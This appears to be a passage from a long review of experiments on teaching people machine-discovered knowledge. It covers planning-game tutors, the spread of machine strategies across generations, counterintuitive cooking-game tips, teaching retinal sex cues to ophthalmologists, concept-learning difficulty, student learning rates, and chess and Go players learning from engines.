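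The second experiment used a more dangerous network, where every route passed through a stop with a 10% chance of a 1,500-point loss. The best strategy is to pick a destination, check the dangerous stop on the way, and switch to another destination if the loss is there. Consul and colleagues analysed 169 of the 201 people they recruited. The table shows average scores over five test rounds.

| Training | Average score | d of the full strategy compared with this group |
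|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of the full strategy | −27 | |
| Demonstrations without switching destinations | −94 | 0.72 |
| Practice alone | −103 | 0.51 |
| Feedback in a smaller network | −108 | 0.53 |

The program averages 51 points, so its demonstrations closed about half the gap between it and people who practised alone. The people in the second row are the most informative comparison, because they also watched demonstrations by a program in a network of the same size. Those demonstrations lacked only the idea of switching, and they helped no more than practice did.

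Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2024), in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*, made the game more like ordinary life by giving players unreliable information. Looking at an airport gives only a rough estimate of its value, and a player can pay to look again. The tutor starts with a network of eight airports and a choice between two clicks, then works up to 60 airports and more choices. If the learner chooses badly, the tutor highlights the better click and makes the learner wait a few seconds.

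This study had the better controls. Of the 330 people recruited, 293 remained after exclusions. Some trained with the tutor, some practised alone, and some had a dummy tutor that gave the same kinds of demonstrations and feedback but chose clicks at random. Everyone then played ten rounds without help on the full network. The median score was 22.67 with the real tutor, 14.11 with the dummy and 11.46 with practice alone. The real tutor's advantage over the dummy was 8.6 points, roughly half a standard deviation judging by the spread of the scores. The two control groups did not differ significantly, so most of the improvement came from the strategy rather than from demonstrations or extra attention.

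People trained by the tutor scored about the same as the program that had taught them, which managed 22.41 on the same networks. Yet they made the click the program would have made only about 32% of the time. Heindrich and colleagues found out why by looking at which parts of the strategy people had picked up:

| Part of the strategy | Tutor | Dummy tutor | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at a possible destination first | 84% | 55% | 23% |
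| Work back from the destination to the start in most rounds | 71% | 43% | 16% |
| Agree with the program on whether to look again (mean agreement) | 18% | 9% | 8% |

Most people learned where to look first, but few learned when to pay for a second look. The most common mistake was spending too long choosing a destination, which wasted a few cheap clicks but rarely led to a bad route. The most valuable part of the strategy was therefore the easiest to learn. A measure that counts only exact matches with the machine, such as the one used to score the grandmasters' puzzles, would have missed much of this success.

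The match with the program depends partly on which program was chosen. Heindrich and colleagues later improved it, and in simulations the new version scored 5.6 points more on average than the one they had taught. People might have learned the better strategy just as well, but nobody has tested that. The test also came straight after training and used the same kind of game. According to Consul and colleagues, an earlier study by Lieder's group found that people could remember such strategies and use them in new games with a similar structure.

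### Passing a discovery on

A strategy that people can learn from a machine may disappear when they have to learn it from one another. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in a 1,155-person experiment modelled on how customs and skills pass between generations.

Players made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes, and each move added or subtracted a fixed number of points. A cautious player could keep earning 200 points per move, for at most 2,000. To reach the part of the network where moves earned 400, a player first had to accept at least three losses of 50. The highest possible score was 2,650, from three of these losses and seven moves at 400. Players could see only the next moves, so taking the losses looked like a mistake.

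A neural network tried the cautious strategy first and discovered the better one in about five minutes of training. Brinkmann and colleagues then set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the first-generation players were machines, and the other 15 populations were entirely human.

Later players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. For each of four networks, they watched the chosen player's solution, copied it, and then tried the network alone. Finally, they solved four new networks, and these solutions became the demonstrations for the next generation. Every network was different, so players could not pass on a memorised route. They also had no way to pass on written advice.

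None of the 195 people in the first generation found the better strategy. Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one found it and four learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine, and at least one person in each of these populations scored above 2,000, which is impossible without the strategy. Nine of the 15 mixed populations kept the strategy until the end.

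These counts are generous, since a population counted as keeping the strategy as long as its best player scored above 2,000. Average scores show how widely the benefit spread. In the first generation to learn from the machines, people in mixed populations scored 405 points more on average than those in all-human ones. Three generations later, the advantage was 229 points, with an interval from 72 to 407. About 57% of the advantage therefore survived three handovers, or roughly 83% per handover if the loss was steady. The experiment was too short to show whether the advantage would level off or disappear.

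Many people also understood the strategy. Between 30% and 50% of each later generation in the mixed populations wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, although they knew that nobody after them would read what they wrote. Almost nobody in the all-human populations wrote this, except in the one population that found the strategy. Some people may have used the strategy without being able to describe it, as in the Island Game.

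Brinkmann and colleagues designed the game to make this outcome possible. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without any machine and could not pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The researchers also left out the roughly 9% of networks in which seeking losses did worse than taking the largest immediate gain. The figure of nine in 15 therefore can't be used to estimate how often real machine discoveries would survive. The experiment shows that a discovery can last if people are unlikely to find it on their own, can learn it from a few examples, and can see that it works.

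The last of these conditions may be the hardest to meet outside the laboratory. Players could see the average scores of the five people or machines available to them as teachers, so they knew whom to copy. When Brinkmann and colleagues simulated populations whose members chose their teachers at random, adding machines did not help the strategy last. A doctor or manager often cannot tell whether a colleague's good results come from a better method, easier cases or luck.

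### Tips that look wrong

A one-sentence tip is easier to pass on than a demonstration, but people can easily ignore it. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, looked for the single tip that would most improve people's play in a kitchen-management game. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible.

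The program first learns the game well enough to estimate how good each decision is in the long run. Then it uses records of earlier players to calculate how much better they would have done by following each possible tip. It favours tips that correct serious mistakes over tips that correct common ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of players make a mistake that wastes one time step, and 10% make another that wastes eight. Correcting the first saves an average of 0.4 steps per player and correcting the second saves 0.8, so the program would choose the second.

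Bastani and colleagues compared this tip with three alternatives. One group got no tip, one got the tip that experienced players most often recommended, and one got a tip from a simpler program that looked for the most frequent differences between people's play and the best strategy. Among the 1,317 players of the easy version, 35% of those who saw the first program's tip played perfectly in the last of three rounds, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

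In the hard version, 1,011 players had to abandon something they had just learned. They played two rounds with all three workers and found that the server cooked very slowly. Then the chef left, and for the last four rounds the program's tip was "Server should cook twice", which seemed absurd to many players. Experienced players had recommended "Server should cook once".

At first, players followed the human tip much more often than the program's. They also liked it better, and some called the program's tip counterintuitive or bad. But players who had received no tip were about as likely to let the server cook once, so the human tip mostly matched what people would have done anyway. It was also wrong, because the quickest solution requires the server to cook twice.

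The proportion of players who followed the program's tip more than doubled over the four rounds. In the last round, 19% of the players given this tip played perfectly, compared with fewer than 1% in each of the other groups. Players without a tip needed all four rounds to reach the level that players with the program's tip reached in the first. Several players wrote that they had ignored the tip at first and later found that it helped.

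A correct tip can also do harm. The simpler program recommended "Sous-chef should plate twice", which is part of the best solution, but players who saw this tip did worse than those who saw none. The tip concerned the end of the game, when it was too late to fix the real problem, cooking. The correct three-move rule in the Island Game also did harm.

Bastani and colleagues did not test people after removing the tip, so these results combine learning with following advice. People who were told that the server should cook twice also became more likely to make other good decisions that the tip did not mention, such as having the server chop once. This is some evidence of learning, since they seem to have worked out what else had to change. But some of those decisions may be easier to find once the server is cooking.

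The method also only partly predicts teachability. It estimates how much a tip would help someone who follows it, but Bastani and colleagues say that it is difficult to know in advance how many people will. That was the main obstacle in the hard version, where everyone could understand the words but many didn't believe them. A program could multiply each tip's benefit by the proportion of people likely to follow it, but it would need data from similar tips to estimate that proportion. It would also need to consider later rounds, because judging the tips by the first round alone would underestimate the value of "Server should cook twice".

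### Telling a person's sex from a retinal photograph

All these strategies belong to games that researchers invented. Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, provide an example of machine-unique knowledge about the real world. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell from these photographs whether a person was male or female. Eye doctors, who look at such photographs every day, had no way to do this and no reason to think it was possible.

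The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUROC, which here is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen man's photograph as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1. Poplin and colleagues' network reached 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, noted that nobody had yet replicated this result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, then obtained 0.93 with a different method. Their network correctly classified 86.5% of photographs from the same source as its training data, but only 78.6% of those from elsewhere.

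To find out what such a network might be using, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, treated its behaviour as a source of ideas to test. They arrived at nine promising differences between male and female eyes and checked them on a new set of photographs. According to *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a summary of the same research, five of the nine held up. In men's eyes:

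- the blood vessels are longer in total;
- they have more branching points;
- they have more branches;
- they cover more of the upper outer part of the retina;
- the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, is darker.

The researchers then trained 26 ophthalmologists to use these features. Before training, they did no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards, they did significantly better, with an effect size of 2.63.

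That effect is enormous compared with those in the other experiments, but it doesn't mean that the doctors caught up with the network. An effect size measures the gain relative to the differences between people's scores, and if everyone is guessing, those scores differ only by luck. On a test of 100 photographs, the standard deviation from guessing is 5 percentage points, so a gain of 2.63 standard deviations would raise the average from 50% to about 63%. On a test of 40 photographs, the same effect would raise the average to about 71%. The gain in percentage points could be larger if the training helped some doctors much more than others, because their scores would be more spread out.

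*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* gives another indication of how well someone could judge sex from visible features. It describes a formula that combines simple measurements of features such as the colour of the retina, the shape of the optic disc and the position of the arteries. In young adults, the formula reached an AUROC of about 0.78. The table converts each AUROC into the best accuracy it allows, assuming equal numbers of men and women whose scores follow bell curves of equal width.

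| Method | AUROC | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Poplin and colleagues | 0.97 | 91% |
| Neural network, Korot and colleagues | 0.93 | 85% |
| Neural network, mixed hospital patients | 0.80 | 72% |
| Formula using measured features, young adults | 0.78 | 71% |

Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) trained the network in the third row on 135,667 photographs of patients at an eye clinic (*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*). It scored much lower than the other networks and hardly better than the formula, perhaps because eye disease hides the differences or because the photographs varied more in quality. A fair comparison between doctors and a network therefore has to use the same photographs for both.

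The formula improves on guessing by about 50–60% as much as the two best networks do. It also has advantages over a doctor, because a computer measures every feature exactly and weights them optimally. Some of its features differ from those that Delavari and colleagues taught, so its performance isn't a strict upper limit on how well the ophthalmologists could do. Still, they probably remained well behind the best networks.

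The rest of the network's advantage may come from features that nobody has named, or from combining many faint differences that a person cannot weigh at once. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in March 2026, still describes the specific features behind the prediction as elusive. The network may not even rely on the five confirmed differences. Tests on new photographs showed that these differences are real, but the network could be using something else that tends to occur with them. Researchers could check this by altering one feature at a time, for example by lightening the area around the optic disc, and seeing whether the network's prediction changes.

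A doctor can learn a real difference whether or not the network uses it, so this uncertainty matters less for teaching than for explaining the network. A bigger problem for teaching is the lack of a suitable comparison group. The reported gain compares the same ophthalmologists' scores before and after training, and the non-experts' scores show only that the doctors started with no advantage. Doctors might also improve by studying photographs labelled "male" and "female" without being told what to look for, as people did with butterflies and woodpeckers in the earlier experiments. Measuring how much the five features themselves taught the doctors would require a control group that studied the labelled photographs without being told the features.

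Delavari and colleagues chose the problem to test their method, as doctors rarely need a retinal photograph to find out a patient's sex. The Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) presents the work as a step towards finding signs of disease in the same way. Sex is recorded correctly for almost every patient, so researchers can easily check both the network's answers and the doctors'. Disease would be harder to teach because a diagnosis may be wrong or may come years after the photograph.

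## How much concepts and learners differ in measured learning

The results of these experiments depended on both what was taught and who was learning. The grandmasters improved on some of AlphaZero's concepts but not others, and the experts' explanations of circuits seemed to help only people who started out well. Most of the studies taught too few concepts, or too few people, to measure how much each matters. Two other kinds of evidence are better suited to this. Since 1961, psychologists have used the same six kinds of category to compare concepts, and educational software has recorded millions of practice attempts, which researchers can use to estimate how much concepts and students differ.

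### Six ways to sort eight objects

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) asked people to sort eight objects into two categories of four by trial and error. The objects differed in shape, colour and size, with two options for each. *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996) explains that there are 70 ways to divide the objects, but many have the same logic. For example, telling squares from triangles is the same kind of problem as telling black from white. If we count such problems as one, six types remain.

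| Type | Example of a category | Features in the shortest description | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 1 | Easiest |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 4 | Second easiest |
| III | Squares except the small white one, plus the small black triangle | 6 | About equal to IV and V |
| IV | Objects with at least two of these: square, black, large | 6 | About equal to III and V |
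| V | Squares except the small white one, plus the small white triangle | 6 | About equal to III and IV |
| VI | Objects with none or exactly two of these: triangle, white, small | 10 | Hardest |

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) pointed out that this order follows the length of each category's shortest logical description, known as its Boolean complexity. The shortest description of the Type II category is "black and square, or white and triangle", which mentions four features. Type VI needs ten, only two fewer than it would take to list all four members of any category in full.

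Six types are too few to establish a general rule, so Feldman tested 41, using pictures of invented amoebas with three or four features. The 215 participants saw all the examples and non-examples of a species together for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted the same pictures from memory. Accuracy fell as the shortest description of a species got longer. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples". Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy, and they explained less of it for concepts with four features than for those with three.

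This effect is more gradual than Ai and colleagues' cognitive window, where a rule does harm once it exceeds a fixed number of clauses. But people in Feldman's experiment had already seen every picture in the test, so their scores show how easily they could learn and remember a category, which may differ from how well they could apply it to new pictures.

Boolean complexity also requires a list of features with two values each. Aitkin and Feldman acknowledge that it does not extend easily to features with more than two values. To apply it to a chess concept, a researcher would first have to choose the features, and the resulting complexity would depend on that choice.

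### When the order changes

Nosofsky and Palmeri gave 288 students the same six problems with patches of colour instead of shapes. The patches differed in hue, brightness and saturation. From easiest to hardest, the order was now I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Type II was harder than Types III, IV and V, which have longer descriptions, although the difference between Types II and V was not statistically significant.

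The likely reason is that people can easily look at an object's shape and ignore its size, but find it hard to judge a colour's hue while ignoring its brightness. Learning Type II requires ignoring one feature completely, whereas people can learn Type IV from overall similarity, because most members of a category look alike. Nosofsky and Palmeri reproduced the new order with an exemplar model that could not learn to give more weight to some features than others. The same model had reproduced the original order when it could learn this. A short rule may therefore be hard to learn if it depends on features that people can't easily see separately.

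The choice of examples can also change the order, so a ranking of concepts by difficulty may apply only to one way of teaching them. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, taught these categories with patterned squares, which differed less obviously than the original shapes. Students were right 71% of the time while learning Type II and 72% while learning Type IV. In a second experiment, Kurtz used squares with five features and left out borderline members of the Type IV-like category, so that every remaining member had at least four of the category's five typical features. People then learned this category more easily than the one based on a Type II rule.

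Even the instructions can affect how much people appear to learn. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* describes an attempt to repeat the 1961 experiment online. At first, participants took nearly twice as long as laboratory participants to master most of the problems, and many never did. Paying them more made no significant difference. Some thought the rule changed every few minutes, so the researchers added a quiz that people had to pass before starting. The results then came closer to the laboratory's, with everyone mastering Type I, 73% Type II, 56% Type IV and 45% Type VI. A low score can mean that people misunderstood the task, which is worth checking before concluding that a machine's concept is unteachable.

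### Different people find different concepts hard

The order in which concepts are difficult can depend on the learner, so learners differ in more than overall ability. In *Category learning in older adulthood*, Rabi and Minda (2016) taught Types I, II and IV to 35 students with an average age of 18 and 34 adults aged 65 to 85. The students did better on all three, and both groups found Type I easiest. But the students did better on Type II than on Type IV, while the older adults did better on Type IV and were close to guessing on Type II. Earlier studies had found the same reversal in children and monkeys.

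Rabi and Minda suggest that Type II puts the most strain on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A person has to think of a two-part rule, test it and remember which rules have already failed. In both age groups, people who could repeat longer lists of digits backwards tended to do better on Type II. But among the older adults, this relationship was no longer statistically significant after correcting for how many digits they could repeat forwards, so working memory may not be the whole explanation.

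This is an interaction between concept and learner, so we can't predict a result just by adding the concept's general ease to the learner's general ability. A teacher who ranked the two categories by students' scores would choose the wrong one to teach first to older adults. Something similar could happen with a plan from AlphaZero that beginners and grandmasters find hard for different reasons.

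### Measuring learning rates from practice

Educational software records every answer a student gives, so researchers can follow how quickly accuracy improves. The standard tool is the additive factors model, which treats each skill in a course as a separate concept:

log-odds of a correct answer = learner's starting level + concept's easiness + concept's learning rate × number of earlier practice items

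Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A value of 0 means 50% accuracy, and 1.39 means 80%. The model uses them because they have no upper limit, whereas accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Suppose a learner's starting level and a concept's easiness add up to log-odds of −0.5, or 38% accuracy. To reach 80%, the log-odds have to rise by 1.89. This takes 7 practice items with a learning rate of 0.3 and 19 with a rate of 0.1. After 7 items, accuracy would be 83% at the faster rate and 55% at the slower one.

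In this version, everyone learns a given concept at the same rate. A later version, the individual additive factors model, also estimates how much faster or slower than average each student learns. Koedinger and colleagues (2023) applied it to 27 datasets covering mathematics, science, languages and computing, with 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students. They found that students differed a great deal in where they started but very little in how fast they learned, a pattern they called an "astonishing regularity".

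*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student whose starting level was at the 25th percentile typically needed about 13 practice items to reach 80% accuracy, while one at the 75th percentile needed about 4. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate typically needed 8 and 7 items, respectively.

Learning rates varied much more between concepts than between students. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was about seven times as large for concepts (0.132) as for students (0.018). If this also holds when people learn from a machine-learning model, a researcher choosing what to teach would gain more from studying the concepts than from looking for unusually fast learners.

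Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found a similar pattern in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, which used records of more than 15,000 students using MATHia, a mathematics program sold by the researchers' employer, Carnegie Learning. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analyzed more than 612,000 answers from chemistry students at two-year colleges. Students with weaker mathematics started further behind on topics that required it, but they learned those topics at nearly the same rate as everyone else.

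Languages may be an exception. According to KQED's *A group of scientists set out to study quick learners*, learning rates differed more in the six language courses that Koedinger and colleagues studied, which included Chinese vocabulary and the use of "the" in English. Students have to memorise much of this material, and people differ in memory. In mathematics and science, students with poor memories may be able to compensate by reasoning or spotting patterns. Learners might therefore differ more on a machine's idea if they could only memorise it, like the moves in Thompson's chess table, than if they could reason it out.

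### Do students really learn at the same rate?

Whether students' learning rates seem similar depends partly on whether we compare them in absolute or relative terms. The 25th and 75th percentiles differed by only 0.018 per item, but the typical rate was only 0.09. If we centre the gap on that rate, a student at the 75th percentile learned at 0.099 per item and one at the 25th at 0.081, so the first learned about 22% faster. That makes little difference over eight practice items, but could matter over years of study.

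Students also practise for very different lengths of time, which is a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues could reanalyse 26 of the 27 sets of records. In one online course, 16% of the practice sequences supplied 80% of the answers, because a few students practised some skills hundreds of times. The model fits a straight line to each student's progress, although people usually improve quickly at first and then level off.

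Suppose, with invented numbers, that one student's log-odds rise by 2 over the first ten items and another's by 1, and that neither improves after that. Their average rates per item are 0.2 and 0.1 over those ten items but 0.02 and 0.01 over 100 items, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01.

Lee and colleagues therefore refitted the model using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, which was possible for 20 sets of records. The estimated spread of students' learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread of their starting levels hardly changed. In all nine sets where they could compare short practice sequences with long ones, students' learning rates varied more in the short sequences.

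The flattening of the learning curve is only one possible explanation. Another is that some programs stop giving practice once a student has mastered a skill, so fast learners leave short records and struggling students leave long ones. Lee and colleagues do not try to separate these causes. Simpson and colleagues had expected larger differences between students in lessons where everyone gets the same amount of practice, and the results with the ten-attempt limit fit that expectation.

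The new estimates weaken the claim that students learn at nearly the same rate, but they don't show that learners vary more than concepts. With all the data, the typical standard deviation of learning rates was 0.025 across students and roughly 0.10 across concepts. An increase of 118% would bring the figure for students to about 0.055. Limiting practice to ten attempts would probably change the figure for concepts too.

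Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, raises a different objection. Students usually read or watch a lesson before they start practising. Someone who learns a lot from the lesson gets the first questions right, and the model counts this as a high starting level. Two students could therefore have the same measured learning rate even if one understood the explanation immediately and the other learned everything from practice. A study of machine explanations needs to measure this difference, so it has to test people both before and after the explanation.

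None of these records come from students learning something no one had known. Simpson and colleagues expect learning rates to differ much less between students on topics that few of them have met before, but they had not yet tested this. Even if they are right, a learning rate does not measure teachability, because there is no comparison group to show how much the explanations added.

### Help that hinders experts

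Learners can also differ in the help they need. Educational psychologists call it the "expertise reversal effect" when help that benefits novices makes experts do worse than they would without it. For example, a worked solution saves a beginner a long search for a method. An expert who already has a method must read the steps and reconcile them with what they know, which takes time and attention away from learning anything new.

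The table gives an example with invented scores on a transfer test.

| Learners | Problems only | Problems and worked solutions | Effect of the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Experts | 80% | 74% | −6 points |

A reversal requires the experts to do worse with the solutions than without them. If they had scored 80% both times, the solutions would have been useless to them. The average effect can hide a reversal, since a class with equal numbers of novices and experts would show a gain of 4.5 points.

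The effect is a reason to be cautious about testing explanations on beginners and then giving them to professionals. A grandmaster is an expert at chess but may be a novice at one of AlphaZero's concepts, so the best amount of help is not obvious. Too little could leave the concept unclear, and too much could make it hard to pick out from what the grandmaster already knows.

### Who gains from AI tutors

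*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about who benefits when students learn with AI. It reports a randomised experiment with 318 university students, of whom 237 studied game theory and 81 studied Python. Two thirds of each group could use GPT while they studied, did an assignment and reviewed the material. The others had no language model. Everyone then took a 20-minute exam with different problems, without GPT but with access to the course materials.

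To see whether stronger students benefited more, Yi and colleagues fitted this model:

exam score = constant + b₁ × background + b₂ × GPT access + b₃ × background × GPT access

GPT access is 1 for students who had GPT and 0 for the rest. Background is 1, 2 or 3, based on either the ranking of the student's university or a test of prior knowledge. So b₃ is the extra benefit of GPT, in exam points, for each step up in background.

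| Course | b₃ for university ranking | b₃ for prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Python | +1.13 | +1.05 |
| Game theory | +0.13 | +0.03 |

All four estimates favour stronger students, but none is statistically significant, and the two for game theory are close to zero. The Python course had only 27 students without GPT, spread over three levels of background, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference or shown an apparent one by chance.

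Stronger students might benefit more from GPT partly because of how they use it. Usage records show that some students copied its answers, while others tried a problem first, checked the replies or corrected mistakes. The second group did better in the exam, and students with more prior knowledge were more likely to belong to it. But students chose how to use GPT, so the second group's better scores may be due to ability or motivation. Researchers could test whether trying a problem first helps by randomly assigning some students to attempt every problem before asking for help.

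Even a clear advantage for stronger students would be consistent with the expertise reversal effect, because Yi and colleagues excluded anyone who had already studied the subject. Their strongest students were therefore well-prepared beginners. Good preparation can help a beginner use an explanation that would waste an expert's time.

The experiment taught Python and game theory, ordinary course material that teachers already know. The results are therefore evidence about AI as a way to teach, but not direct evidence about how well people can learn machine-unique knowledge.

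### Estimating the separate parts of teachability

To find out how far teachability depends on the concept and how far on the learner, researchers can divide it into parts:

teachability = average + learner's part + concept's part + interaction

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation raises transfer scores by 10 percentage points on average. One concept is harder to teach than most, which lowers the gain by 4 points, and one learner gains more from teaching than most, which raises it by 3. Without an interaction, this learner should gain 9 points on this concept. If the true gain is 15, the interaction is +6, perhaps because the concept suits the learner's existing knowledge.

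A suitable experiment would give each person several concepts to learn. The person would study examples with the machine's explanation for a random half of the concepts, and the same kind of examples without it for the other half. Each concept would then have a taught group and a self-learning group, and researchers could also compare each person's results with and without explanations.

A person can learn a concept for the first time only once, so researchers can't observe how the same person would do on it both with and without the explanation. They can only estimate interactions for groups, such as people with good and poor working memory.

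The table shows how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 percentage points. It assumes that scores on each concept have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier board-game example, and that everyone studies every concept being compared.

| Question | People needed |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation of one concept help? | About 125 |
| Is one concept more teachable than another? | About 250 |
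| Is the difference between two concepts larger for one half of the learners than for the other? | About 1,000 |

Testing people before the lesson could reduce the number of people needed. If the pretest scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the final scores, adjusting for them would roughly halve that number.

Researchers should also choose the scale in advance. An improvement from 50% to 60% and one from 85% to 95% are both 10 points, but the second is about three times as large in log-odds. An interaction can therefore appear on only one of the two scales. A reversal like the one between students and older adults appears on both, because converting scores to log-odds doesn't change their order.

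Measuring one person's teachability takes many concepts. If someone studied ten concepts, five of them with explanations, the standard error of that person's average gain would be about 13 points under the same assumptions. Reducing it to 5 points would take 64 concepts. With fewer concepts, researchers can combine a person's results with those of similar learners, which makes the estimate steadier but pulls it towards the group's average.

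Researchers also need to test many concepts to predict which new ones people can learn. Testing two or three on thousands of people isn't enough, because each concept provides only one observation of how a property such as description length relates to teachability. If the property had a correlation of 0.5 with teachability, researchers would need about 29 concepts for an 80% chance of detecting it, even if they could measure every concept's teachability perfectly. Feldman's 41 types would be enough, but AlphaZero's 13 concepts would not.

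## What professionals learned from game engines and machine proofs

An experimental lesson usually lasts about an hour, but professional players have studied with strong machines for years. Their games are on record, so researchers can examine thousands of players instead of four grandmasters. But nobody randomly assigned players to study with a machine, so the results depend on whom the researchers compared them with. Better play may also come from memorised openings rather than better understanding.

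### Roycroft and the two bishops

Chess experts used to believe that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain defensive formation. In the early 1980s, Kenneth Thompson computed a database of about 121 million arrangements of these pieces, recording for each whether the bishops win and in how many moves. It showed that the bishops win even against that formation.

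Donald Michie's research group wanted to know whether an expert could learn to win this ending. John Roycroft, who edited a magazine about chess endings, joined the group for 18 months from April 1984. He studied the ending using the database, and the researchers later tested his play. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar, but report that he achieved "at least partial mastery" and could not master the whole ending.

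No second expert studied the ending without the database, so we can't measure how much the database taught the first expert. But experts had thought the ending was a draw, so some of what he learned was probably new.

Like Thompson's earlier table, the database showed which moves were good but not why, so Roycroft had to work out the plans himself. He divided a sample of winning play into five phases.

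The group then tried an even harder ending, queen against two bishops. They sent 13 grandmasters a perfectly played 71-move win and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the others, although some may have been too busy.

Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that a program could invent the missing ideas and teach them. Their example of progress by the end of 1988 was a much smaller task than finding a plan for a 71-move win. A program called CIGOL received two positions that were illegal because the kings stood next to each other, on the fourth and fifth rows in one and the fifth and sixth in the other. CIGOL proposed a new relation that linked 4 to 5 and 5 to 6, and the user named it "adjacent".

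### Chess computers as training partners

The first chess computers for sale, in the late 1970s, were weaker than the best players, but they gave ordinary players an opponent whenever they wanted one. Western players could buy them, but Soviet players could not because of a microchip shortage. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to estimate how much the computers helped, with data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

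The estimated benefit is how much more Western players improved than similar Soviet players. Other differences between the countries could also produce that gap. INSEAD Knowledge describes a second comparison that helps test whether computers caused it, from the period when both sides had them. If they did, the gap should have stopped growing in that period.

Access to chess computers improved people's play, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that only players weaker than the available computers benefited. Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players who trained with computers did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers didn't make them.

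This is good evidence that people can improve by practising against a machine, and it has a better comparison group than most studies of professionals. It is weak evidence about whether people can learn things from a machine that no human knows, because chess masters probably already knew nearly everything that could be learned from these computers.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go players had no comparable tutor until much later. Bilalić and colleagues put the best earlier program, Crazy Stone, at about 2,000 Elo points, when the best people were close to 4,000. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185, while no person has exceeded 3,900. Taken literally, a gap of 1,285 points means a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600.

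Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen, which required 58 billion simulated game patterns. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played new moves more often, and these moves became associated with better play.

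The comparison group is professionals from earlier years, so anything else that changed around 2016 could have contributed. An earlier study gives a better idea of the timing. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, scored 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with what they call the Human–AI Gap:

gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

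If the program's move gives a 56% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the gap is four percentage points. This measure gives credit for moves nearly as good as the program's, unlike the marking of the grandmasters' puzzles. The average gap was 3.49 points but the median was 1.68, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the loss.

Shin, Kim and Kim compared Go players' performance in three periods. Before March 2016, players had no superhuman program to learn from. From then until October 2017, they could study AlphaGo's games but could not use the program to analyze positions themselves. After that, they could use open-source programs such as Leela Zero, which show the chance of winning and the likely continuation after any move. Players did not improve meaningfully in the second period, but did in the third. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people need to see a machine's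 reasoning, not just its actions.

Another explanation is that players needed more practice. With an open-source program, they could explore thousands of positions from their own games, while they had only a limited number of examples from AlphaGo. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let one group of players explore any position but see only the best move, and let another group also see the continuations and winning chances.

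### Who gained most

The new programs helped some professionals more than others. Bilalić and colleagues summarise a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of professionals' moves hardly changed until a free neural-network program came out in 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points within two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Choi and colleagues also found larger gains among less skilled professionals and early in the game.

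Age may matter because older players have more habits to unlearn, but younger players may have spent more time with the software. Telling these explanations apart would require records of how long each person used it.

The most useful comparison is between Korean professionals doing military service, who had no access to the new programs, and their colleagues outside the army. Bilalić and colleagues report that, in another study by Shin's group, only the players outside the army improved significantly. The soldiers lived through the same years and could have heard about the same new ideas, so general progress in Go is less likely to explain the difference.

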